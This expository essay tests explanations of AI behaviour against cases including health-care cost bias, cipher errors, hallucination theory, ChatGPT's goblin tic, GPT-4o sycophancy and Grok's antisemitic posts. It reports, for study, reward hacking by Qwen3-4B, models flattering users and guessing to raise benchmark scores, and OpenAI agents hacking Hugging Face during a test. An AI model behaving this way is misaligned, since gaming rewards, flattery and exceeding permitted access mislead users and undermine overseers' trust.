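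An explanation passes the intervention test if changing the stated cause changes the behaviour in the way the explanation implies. Researchers test a mechanism by altering part of the network, and they test the role of an objective or a set of training examples by changing it and retraining the model. The counting experiment doesn't test the role of the objective, because it varied only the question. Retraining a large model many times is expensive, so researchers often estimate the effect instead.

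An explanation passes the specificity test if it singles out this behaviour from the alternatives. One way to check is to ask whether it would fit equally well if the model had done the opposite. "The model learned to predict deaths" would fit whether the model gave asthmatics a higher or a lower risk, whereas "Asthmatics went straight to intensive care" fits only the lower one. Storrs and Kriegeskorte ask for a similar check when researchers use networks to explain brain activity. Untrained networks with random weights account for a small but significant part of that activity, so a match means little until a rival explanation has done worse.

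The intensive-care explanation is specific. Its predictions have some support, since other groups who probably get early care also looked safe, but Caruana and colleagues saw those patterns before they suggested the cause. Editing the asthma curve changes the readable model's score, which confirms that the model uses the curve but not that intensive care produced it. Withholding intensive care from asthmatics would test that cause directly but would be unethical. Retraining on asthmatics who had received ordinary care would be a reasonable substitute if the records contained enough of them.

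The same paper contains an explanation that passes none of the tests. In the pneumonia model, the risk curve for age jumps slightly at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that many patients in the 1990s retired at around 65, which may have affected their activity, their health insurance and their willingness to seek care early. This sounds plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the jump and don't use it to predict anything else. They also couldn't vary the supposed cause, because neither retirement nor insurance was among the 46 facts about each patient. The explanation would fit a fall in risk just as well, since retired people have more time to see a doctor and most Americans qualify for public health insurance at 65.

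Caruana and colleagues call it only "one possible explanation". For another jump, at 86, they propose training on a different sample of patients to see whether the jump persists. That would show whether it is real but would not explain why it occurs.

An explanation thought of afterwards can still be sound. The model's curve for heart rate also looked odd, because the risk hardly varied between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

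## Explanations from the training objective

In the pneumonia project, knowing the objective wasn't enough to reveal the asthma pattern. Starting from the objective has worked much better in three other cases: an unfair gap in American health care, some odd mistakes by chatbots, and made-up facts that language models state with confidence.

### Predicting cost to find need

Many large US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex health needs. They choose these patients using commercial software that gives each patient a risk score. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, patients who score in the 97th percentile or above are automatically put forward for enrolment, while enrolment for those in the 55th to 96th percentiles may depend on their doctor.

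Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product of this kind. It reached 70 million patients a year, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study. The researchers compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their actual health. At the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

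The explanation is that the software predicted the cost of a patient's future care. Its designers used cost as a proxy for need, which seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. According to Scientific American, spending on Black patients also tended to include more emergency visits, for example for complications of diabetes.

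A hypothetical example shows how this produces the gap. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $800 on each condition of a Black patient, and the software predicts everyone's costs perfectly. A white patient with a predicted cost of $4,000 then has four conditions, while a Black patient with the same predicted cost has five, or 25% more. More accurate predictions would not narrow this gap, and the usual accuracy test, which compares predicted costs with actual ones, would not detect it. This is an example of the proxy problem, in which a model that predicts a stand-in well also reproduces every systematic difference between the stand-in and what the model's designers care about.

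Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on enrolment. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced healthier white patients above the risk threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those getting extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so they were over-represented in the programme even before the simulated change, and the software would have passed a check that looked only for under-representation.

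The researchers then took their findings to the manufacturer. The company found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new version that predicted a combination of cost and health, with health measured by the number of active chronic conditions a patient would have. By one measure, this cut the bias by 86%.

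This is an unusually good result on the intervention test, although the 86% slightly overstates the new version's improvement. The researchers judged alternatives by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients at the same score, so a model trained to predict chronic conditions was likely to do well. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need, though a much closer one than cost.

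There is less evidence on the prediction test. The company's national data confirmed the gap on new patients, but only for the same software. A stronger test would take a different product that predicts cost and use the difference in spending to forecast the size of its gap.

"The software learned to predict cost" is too vague by itself, because it would fit a gap in either direction. To explain the direction, we have to add that health systems spent less on Black patients. With that fact added, the explanation also does better than a rival one, that the training data included too few Black patients. If that were the cause, the software should have predicted costs badly, but SCAN Health Plan's slides describe its cost predictions as accurate.

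### Mistakes forecast in advance

Obermeyer and colleagues found a gap and then explained it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead started from the objective and predicted mistakes before looking for them. "Autoregression" means predicting each word from the ones before it.

McCoy and colleagues predicted what language models would do well from the task they were trained on, a method borrowed from biology and cognitive science. For example, Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later. This alone suggests that the bird has a good memory for places, and in tests it does outperform the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on buried seeds. Developers train language models to predict Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues concluded that a model should do better on tasks that people often write about than on equally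 simple rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text rather than an unlikely one. They also expected the probability of the question to matter, but less than that of the answer.

The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "How" becomes "Ubj". People on web forums use this shift, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. Anyone who knows the rule can decode any message with any shift, so the size of the shift and the content of the message should not matter.

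McCoy and colleagues expected both to matter to a language model. A rare shift should be harder because the model has seen fewer examples of it in training. For the content of the message, their argument rests on Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of each candidate output is proportional to a product:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate fits the coded message, and the second how common it is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every candidate but one, so the second makes no difference. But a neural network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it rates the correct decoding as fitting ten times better than some wrong sentence, but the wrong sentence is a hundred times more common. The wrong sentence then scores ten times higher overall. McCoy and colleagues claim only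 that the network's answers should look as if it calculated these two factors, not that it does.

To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site and had another language model swap some words for unlikely ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words in the altered sentences to make very unlikely sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the very unlikely ones. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it got 97% of the likely ones right and 53% of the very unlikely ones. The letter-counting result with 29 and 30 came from the same project.

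Rare tasks were harder too. A shift of 13 is about 60 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 2, and both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 did much better with it. When GPT-4 had to undo a shift of 12, it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Misapplying the rule would have produced gibberish, but this is a grammatical English sentence with the wrong content. Rarity also mattered in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

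The third forecast also held up. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21% right for likely inputs and 11% for unlikely ones, a smaller difference than for outputs. GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect. McCoy and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that language models failed at ciphers because they process tokens rather than single letters and so don't know how words are spelled. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

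This case does best of the three on the prediction test. It also does well on specificity, since a model that had simply learned the rule for shifting letters would have been equally accurate on all three sets of sentences. But a model trained to fill in missing words in the same text would also learn which sentences are common, and would presumably make similar mistakes. The results therefore support the claim that the model learned to predict Internet text more strongly than they support any claim about the *next* word in particular.

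McCoy and colleagues did not test the objective's effect by training a model on a different one. OpenAI came closer to such a test in 2024 when it released o1, a model trained to work through problems in steps before answering. If the mistakes come from next-word prediction, training for something else should reduce them, but some should remain if next-word prediction is still part of the training.

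In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found both effects in o1. On the cipher task, o1 got 47% of the least likely answers right and 92% of the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap was no smaller (45 percentage points, against 38 for GPT-4). o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order.

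They also counted the tokens o1 used before answering, which revealed differences that the scores didn't. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the second task. The comparison with GPT-4 is only a loose test of the objective's effect, because OpenAI hasn't published exactly how it trained o1, and the two models may differ in many other ways.

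A later paper, *Strategy-Induct* (2026), uses shift ciphers to test a method for writing better instructions for language models. It cites an earlier finding that both GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B do well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse with rarer ones, so the pattern isn't limited to OpenAI's models. The new method helped most on the rare shifts, and it also improved some weaker reasoning models. The paper suggests that its instructions may help models wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. Difficulty with wrapping can't be the whole reason rare shifts are hard, because models handle a shift of 13 well even though it wraps half the letters.

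Better models have since replaced all of these, so the accuracies are now of historical interest. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that a model that still makes mistakes will make more of them when the answer is unlikely, not that language models couldn't do such tasks.

### False statements from true data

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

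One obvious cause is that the training text contains false statements. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof compares writing true statements with a simpler task, which is to label statements as valid or erroneous. Half of the statements to be labelled come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the labeller, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when its probability is above 1/|E|. Then:

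error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when labelling) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible valid statements, and δ (delta) measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the data.

The labeller can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement less probability than it should. If δ is small, the model's total probability for rejected statements matches the total in the data, so the missing probability must go to other rejected statements. The valid ones can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors.

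Each birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is tiny. If somebody's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the others, and labelling dates as right or wrong is no better than tossing a coin. The lower bound on the model's error rate is about twice this labelling error rate of one half, so a model that answers such questions in line with its training data will almost always be wrong.

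The training objective tends to keep δ small. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid every error, but it would be very bad at predicting text, so training would change it. More precisely, if the model's total probability for accepted statements were too high or too low, multiplying all of those probabilities by the same number would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch.

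Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often hallucinations should occur, using a method from Alan Turing. If many of the things in a sample appear only once, a larger sample would probably contain many new ones. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data therefore estimates how often the model will face facts that never appeared there. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The birthdays it gets wrong aren't necessarily the ones it saw once, because it may have memorised those.

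The "at least 20%" figure is a simplification that works only for very large datasets. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, one of which shrinks as the data grows. With δ equal to zero, the guaranteed rate is about 18% for 100 million training facts and about 8% for one million.

The argument also implies that models should make few mistakes where the data follows a pattern, as in spelling, or repeats the same facts, such as country capitals. Models rarely get either wrong. Both examples come from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, published in *Nature*.

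In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by intervening in controlled simulations. As they raised the share of facts that appeared once, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about zero. They also gave extra weight in training to 312 examples, about 6% of the data. This made the models' probabilities match the data less well and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues' inequality permits this trade-off but does not guarantee it. The simulations were much simpler than the training of a commercial model, but Miao and Kearns varied both of the quantities that matter in the theory.

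Some false answers have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, reliably gets this right by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek-V3 was a poor model for the task, since no fact was missing.

A more basic complaint is about the theory's idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper defines errors separately, but still assumes that the training text contains no false statements. This assumption is harmless for the lower bound, because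 false training text would probably add errors, but it makes the theory a poor guide to the actual error rate of a model trained on the Internet.

### Why guessing pays

The lower bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Developers train models extensively after pretraining, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can always decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess largely because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

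A penalty for errors changes this. If a guess has probability *p* of being right and an error costs *L* points, the average score for guessing is:

*p* − *L* × (1 − *p*)

"I don't know" still scores zero, so guessing pays only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). For a guess that is 60% likely to be right, the results are:

| Points lost for an error | Average score for the guess | Confidence above which guessing pays |
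|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They also found that this kind of marking distorted a comparison on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy put the less reliable model ahead.

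For the *Nature* version, the researchers tried a simple remedy on four leading models from different companies. Each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, which gives developers who care about the usual score a reason not to use it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and scored by that rule, the remedy improved results at every penalty for errors. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the remedy, all four models had negative scores when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

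That experiment shows which practices a scoring rule makes attractive, but not that models hallucinate *because* of the scoring. Unlike a training objective, a benchmark influences a model only if developers choose data, methods and models with its scores in mind, as Kalai and colleagues say they do. Testing whether scoring causes hallucinations would require two otherwise similar models, one developed with penalties for errors and one without. In a talk about *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". There is still little direct evidence on the effect of scoring, whereas a proof and some experiments support the argument about pretraining.

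The complaint about grading isn't new either, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes the novel part as the claim that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because special tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many popular tests that favour guessing.

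### "It only predicts the next word"

The common explanation that a chatbot is only predicting the next word usually fails the specificity test. GPT-4 was predicting the next word when it decoded a message correctly and when it wrote about the apocalypse, and it would have been doing the same if it had refused to answer.

There is a mathematical reason why the phrase rules out so little. Any way of assigning probabilities to whole texts is equivalent to a series of predictions about the next word:

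P(w₁ w₂ w₃ …) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × …

This equation applies both to a source that always tells the truth and to one that always lies. Kalai and colleagues write that, statistically, the description is no more significant than the fact that a human speaker produces one word at a time. It specifies the form of the output but not its content, so it can't show that a model is unable to do something, such as arithmetic.

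The phrase also leaves out other influences on a finished chatbot, including rewards added after pretraining and the software around the model. CSET reports that users noticed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to criticise China's ruling party. When users ran the downloaded weights themselves, the refusals disappeared, because they had come from the surrounding system. The model was predicting the next token in both settings, so next-token prediction couldn't explain the difference.

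McCoy and colleagues avoid the objection because their explanation includes what the model learned to predict. Any pattern of mistakes is consistent with a model predicting the next word, but if one sentence is common in its training text and another is rare, their explanation implies more mistakes on the rare one. McCoy and colleagues would have been wrong if GPT-4 had done better on the shuffled sentences. Similarly, if a pretrained model got the capitals of large countries wrong as often as the birthdays of obscure people, that would be strong evidence against Kalai and colleagues' explanation.

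The objection is even weaker against Obermeyer and colleagues. Every language model can be described as predicting the next word, but the health-care software didn't have to predict cost. When its manufacturer had it predict another quantity instead, most of the gap went away.

However, all three explanations are about rates, and one objective can be compatible with several behaviours. McCoy and colleagues can explain why GPT-4 fails more often on a rare cipher and why its wrong answers tend to be fluent English, but not why it wrote about the apocalypse in particular.

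## Explanations from rewards and instructions

Nearly all language models start by learning to predict the next token, but each developer chooses its own rewards and instructions. These can therefore explain habits that appear in one company's models but not in another's. Developers have published such explanations for a rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, an earlier period when it flattered users, and a day when the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages.

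### How a reward changes a model

Developers rarely rely on a single reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards for several things, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How the model turns out depends on which rewards the developers choose and how much weight they give each.

Developers usually add a constraint as well, in the form of a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens if training strikes the best possible balance between the reward and this penalty. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For any given prompt, the result is:

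new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β (beta) is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 answer in 1,000, answers with goblins score one point more than answers without, and β is 2. Training then multiplies the odds of a goblin mention by e², or about 7.4, and the rate rises to about 7 in 1,000. If the developers repeat the training starting from that model, the rate rises to about 5 in 100.

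Under this formula, a trait that the model never shows will never appear, however high its reward. But a network's probabilities are rarely exactly zero, so training can make a very rare trait common.

The developers don't have to intend this. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common whenever answers with that trait tend to carry more weight in the formula, whatever the reason. If the reward is for playfulness and playful answers mention goblins more often, training will increase mentions of goblins even though mentioning them isn't rewarded. Much the same happens if developers skip the training and instead have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

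The formula treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only under one system prompt should not change the model's answers under other prompts. In practice, training can't fully separate the prompts, because the same parameters produce the answers to all of them. An adjustment that raises the score under one prompt may also change the model's answers under another, where they aren't scored.

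### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

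The numbers rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and in the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", the company asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that if the models had only picked up an Internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

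The system prompt was part of the explanation, but mentions of the creatures had increased from one model to the next, so the investigators suspected the training for the personality feature. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score outputs that mentioned the creatures higher.

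That figure is a count of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The comparison also held the task constant but not the rest of the answer, and answers that mention goblins may be livelier in other ways. Rescoring the same answers with the goblins edited out would show whether the reward favoured the word or only the style around it. Either kind of reward would make goblins more common, but the difference matters for the remedy, because a reward for the style might encourage another verbal tic after the goblins were gone. OpenAI did find other tics of this kind, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

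The audit still didn't explain why goblins appeared in ordinary conversations, since the reward had applied only under the Nerdy prompt. The investigators tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, both with the prompt and without it. The two rates grew by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the personality training.

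Goblins also spread through fine-tuning data, because developers often fine-tune a model on text that a model has written. The Nerdy reward favoured playful outputs, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its outputs then went into the fine-tuning data as examples to copy. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from this loop and how much from direct transfer.

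OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Users soon found the instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces. OpenAI then published its account, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

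### Testing the goblin explanation

OpenAI's explanation is specific. The company compared outputs with and without the creatures and found one reward that favoured them, whereas "rewards shaped the model" would fit any habit. A reward for playful language would be a poor explanation for a rise in legal jargon. It is less clear why the model mentioned goblins rather than, say, wizards. A reward can only make existing behaviour more common, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the model first mentioned goblins, though it says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

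There is less evidence that the explanation can predict behaviour, because OpenAI worked backwards from the habit. The goblins' persistence in GPT-5.5 supports the explanation, since the habit should have disappeared with the Nerdy personality if its prompt had been the whole cause. A better test would be to train a model from the start without the reward and on filtered data, but OpenAI's account gives no results from such a model. Outside researchers have not supplied this evidence either. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

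OpenAI doesn't report any test in which it removed the reward and changed nothing else. Retiring the personality reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4, but that changed the instructions and not the training. The company then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data together. If later models mention fewer goblins, this won't show that the reward was responsible, because the filtering should reduce mentions whatever caused them.

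A proper test would train two copies of a model from the same starting point on the same data, with the Nerdy reward on for only one. A third copy, with the reward on and the creature words filtered out, would show how much of the spread depends on the fine-tuning loop. This would be expensive for a large model, although the company could probably rerun just the personality training.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to an outside test in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using two small open-weight models. They fine-tuned the models under a single system prompt on answers that all contained the word "goblin", then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. One model, Qwen3-4B, mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under the training prompt and 39% under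 the others.

When the training prompt described a "Playful Mentor", however, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, where it was 61.9 percentage points more common than under the others. Zhao and colleagues think that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. In their view, training under a prompt that brings out a persona close to the default changes the default too, so the habit spreads to other prompts. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, the further a prompt took Qwen3-4B from its default, the less the habit spread (a correlation of 0.72).

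This fits poorly with OpenAI's account, because the Nerdy prompt also asks for a playful mentor, yet the goblin mentions still spread beyond that prompt. Several differences might explain the discrepancy. A commercial model has been through much more training, and Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training affects how widely a behavior spreads. After they taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, flattery that it later learned under other prompts spread more widely, and the average gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. OpenAI also had the loop through its fine-tuning data. And OpenAI used reinforcement learning, while the goblin experiment trained the model to copy examples.

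In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-4B solve programming problems under a scoring program with a flaw. The model could define its own test, one that always passed, and get full marks for a wrong solution. Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called reward hacking. The untrained model never did it. After training under a prompt about programming, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. (Narrow training can also lead to much broader misbehaviour than this.)

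In the same experiment, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated the cheating, but also most of the improvement in programming. Zhao and colleagues instead penalised only changes in how the model answered without a system prompt. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tried, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary training and 38% before training. OpenAI might have contained the goblins with a penalty of this kind, though nobody has tried it on a model of that size.

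### Flattery in GPT-4o

About seven months before it first noticed the goblins, OpenAI had a more serious problem with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late that Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

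OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a fuller and more complicated account. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

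A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the balance by 0.12 points in favour of flattery. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.08 points higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 points higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Neither change causes this by itself, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

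Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update had made them less balanced, but it doesn't show which part. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes only that each change "may have played a part". Finding out which changes were responsible would take a lot of work, because testing every combination of just three changes takes eight training runs.

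The direction of the problem was easier to foresee. Wu and colleagues describe research from 2023 in which people often preferred answers that matched the view they had already stated. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that a reward based on users' approval would encourage agreement. But OpenAI's checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, as people tend to when a model agrees with them. OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

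Research on other models makes the explanation more plausible. Shapira and colleagues describe most earlier evidence on how human feedback increases sycophancy as observational, so it doesn't separate the possible causes. In their own experiments, learned rewards often favoured agreement over correction, and the size and direction of this tilt predicted which way the model would drift. Wu and colleagues cite a study that fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on consequential tasks, and they affirmed false beliefs more often. These studies don't establish how much the thumbs-up reward contributed in April 2025.

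### Grok's instructions

Instructions are much easier to test than rewards, because a developer can delete a line and rerun the model within minutes. On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". This gave its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, reason to test Grok's instructions in this way.

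Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. An update to the surrounding software had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation removes a part to see what changes) and narrowed the problem down to three lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company said that together these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo any hate speech already in the thread.

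Ablation is the right kind of test, and if xAI did it well, it has better evidence of a cause than OpenAI has for either of its cases. But xAI published its conclusion without the results, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with each line removed. An instruction to match the tone of a post also explains hateful replies in hateful threads, but not some of the Nazi references, which Engadget reports came without any prompting.

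xAI went further and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. This is hard to accept, because the effect of an instruction depends on what training has taught the model to do with it. Zhao and colleagues gave two versions of Qwen3-4B the same instruction to refuse harmful requests. The original accepted none of them, while a version that the researchers had trained to accept such requests still accepted 26.2%. The three lines may have been what set Grok off, but another model might have responded to them with nothing worse than rudeness.

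Other people gave different explanations before xAI had finished its own. Musk posted that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) pointed to a published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That instruction is similar to one of the lines xAI later blamed, but the wording is different. Czopek thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably played a role too. All of these factors could have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much from xAI's published account.

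Changing an instruction can also stop a behaviour that had another cause, as OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex was meant to do. xAI made a similar change a week after the antisemitic posts, because its new model, Grok 4, was looking up Musk's opinions when users asked for its views on controversial subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model inferred that it should align with xAI or Musk, and that xAI responded by rewriting the system prompt. Such a fix is useful evidence about what controls a behaviour, but weaker evidence about what caused it.

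### What outsiders can check

A customer could have discovered the link between goblins and the Nerdy personality by asking ChatGPT the same questions under each personality setting and counting how often goblins came up. Finding the reward, however, required the outputs from training and their scores, which customers couldn't see. Outsiders also lacked GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and the old instructions that xAI's software had brought back. Both companies found the causes after the behaviour had reached the public, and nobody outside appears to have confirmed OpenAI's audit or xAI's ablations.

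OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against goblins, so anyone can compare the model's answers with and without it. This comparison tests how well the instruction works, but it can't show whether the Nerdy reward caused the goblin habit.

Wu and colleagues describe an older set of verbal tics that researchers had to study without such records. In 2024 Juzek and Ward compared scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-3.5 and identified 21 overused words. Comparisons between models suggested that training on human preferences was partly responsible, but the exact mechanism is still unsettled. OpenAI could explain much more about the goblins because it could look up the scores.

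A developer's own account deserves some caution, particularly when it affects who is responsible for the harm. Old code restored by accident is a more comfortable explanation for xAI than a fault in how it trained the model. OpenAI had less to lose by explaining the goblins, which were mostly harmless, and it admits in its account of GPT-4o that it ignored a warning from its testers.

Outsiders sometimes get better access, which can change the explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. With outside access, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the test was scored, not by stealing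 the answers.

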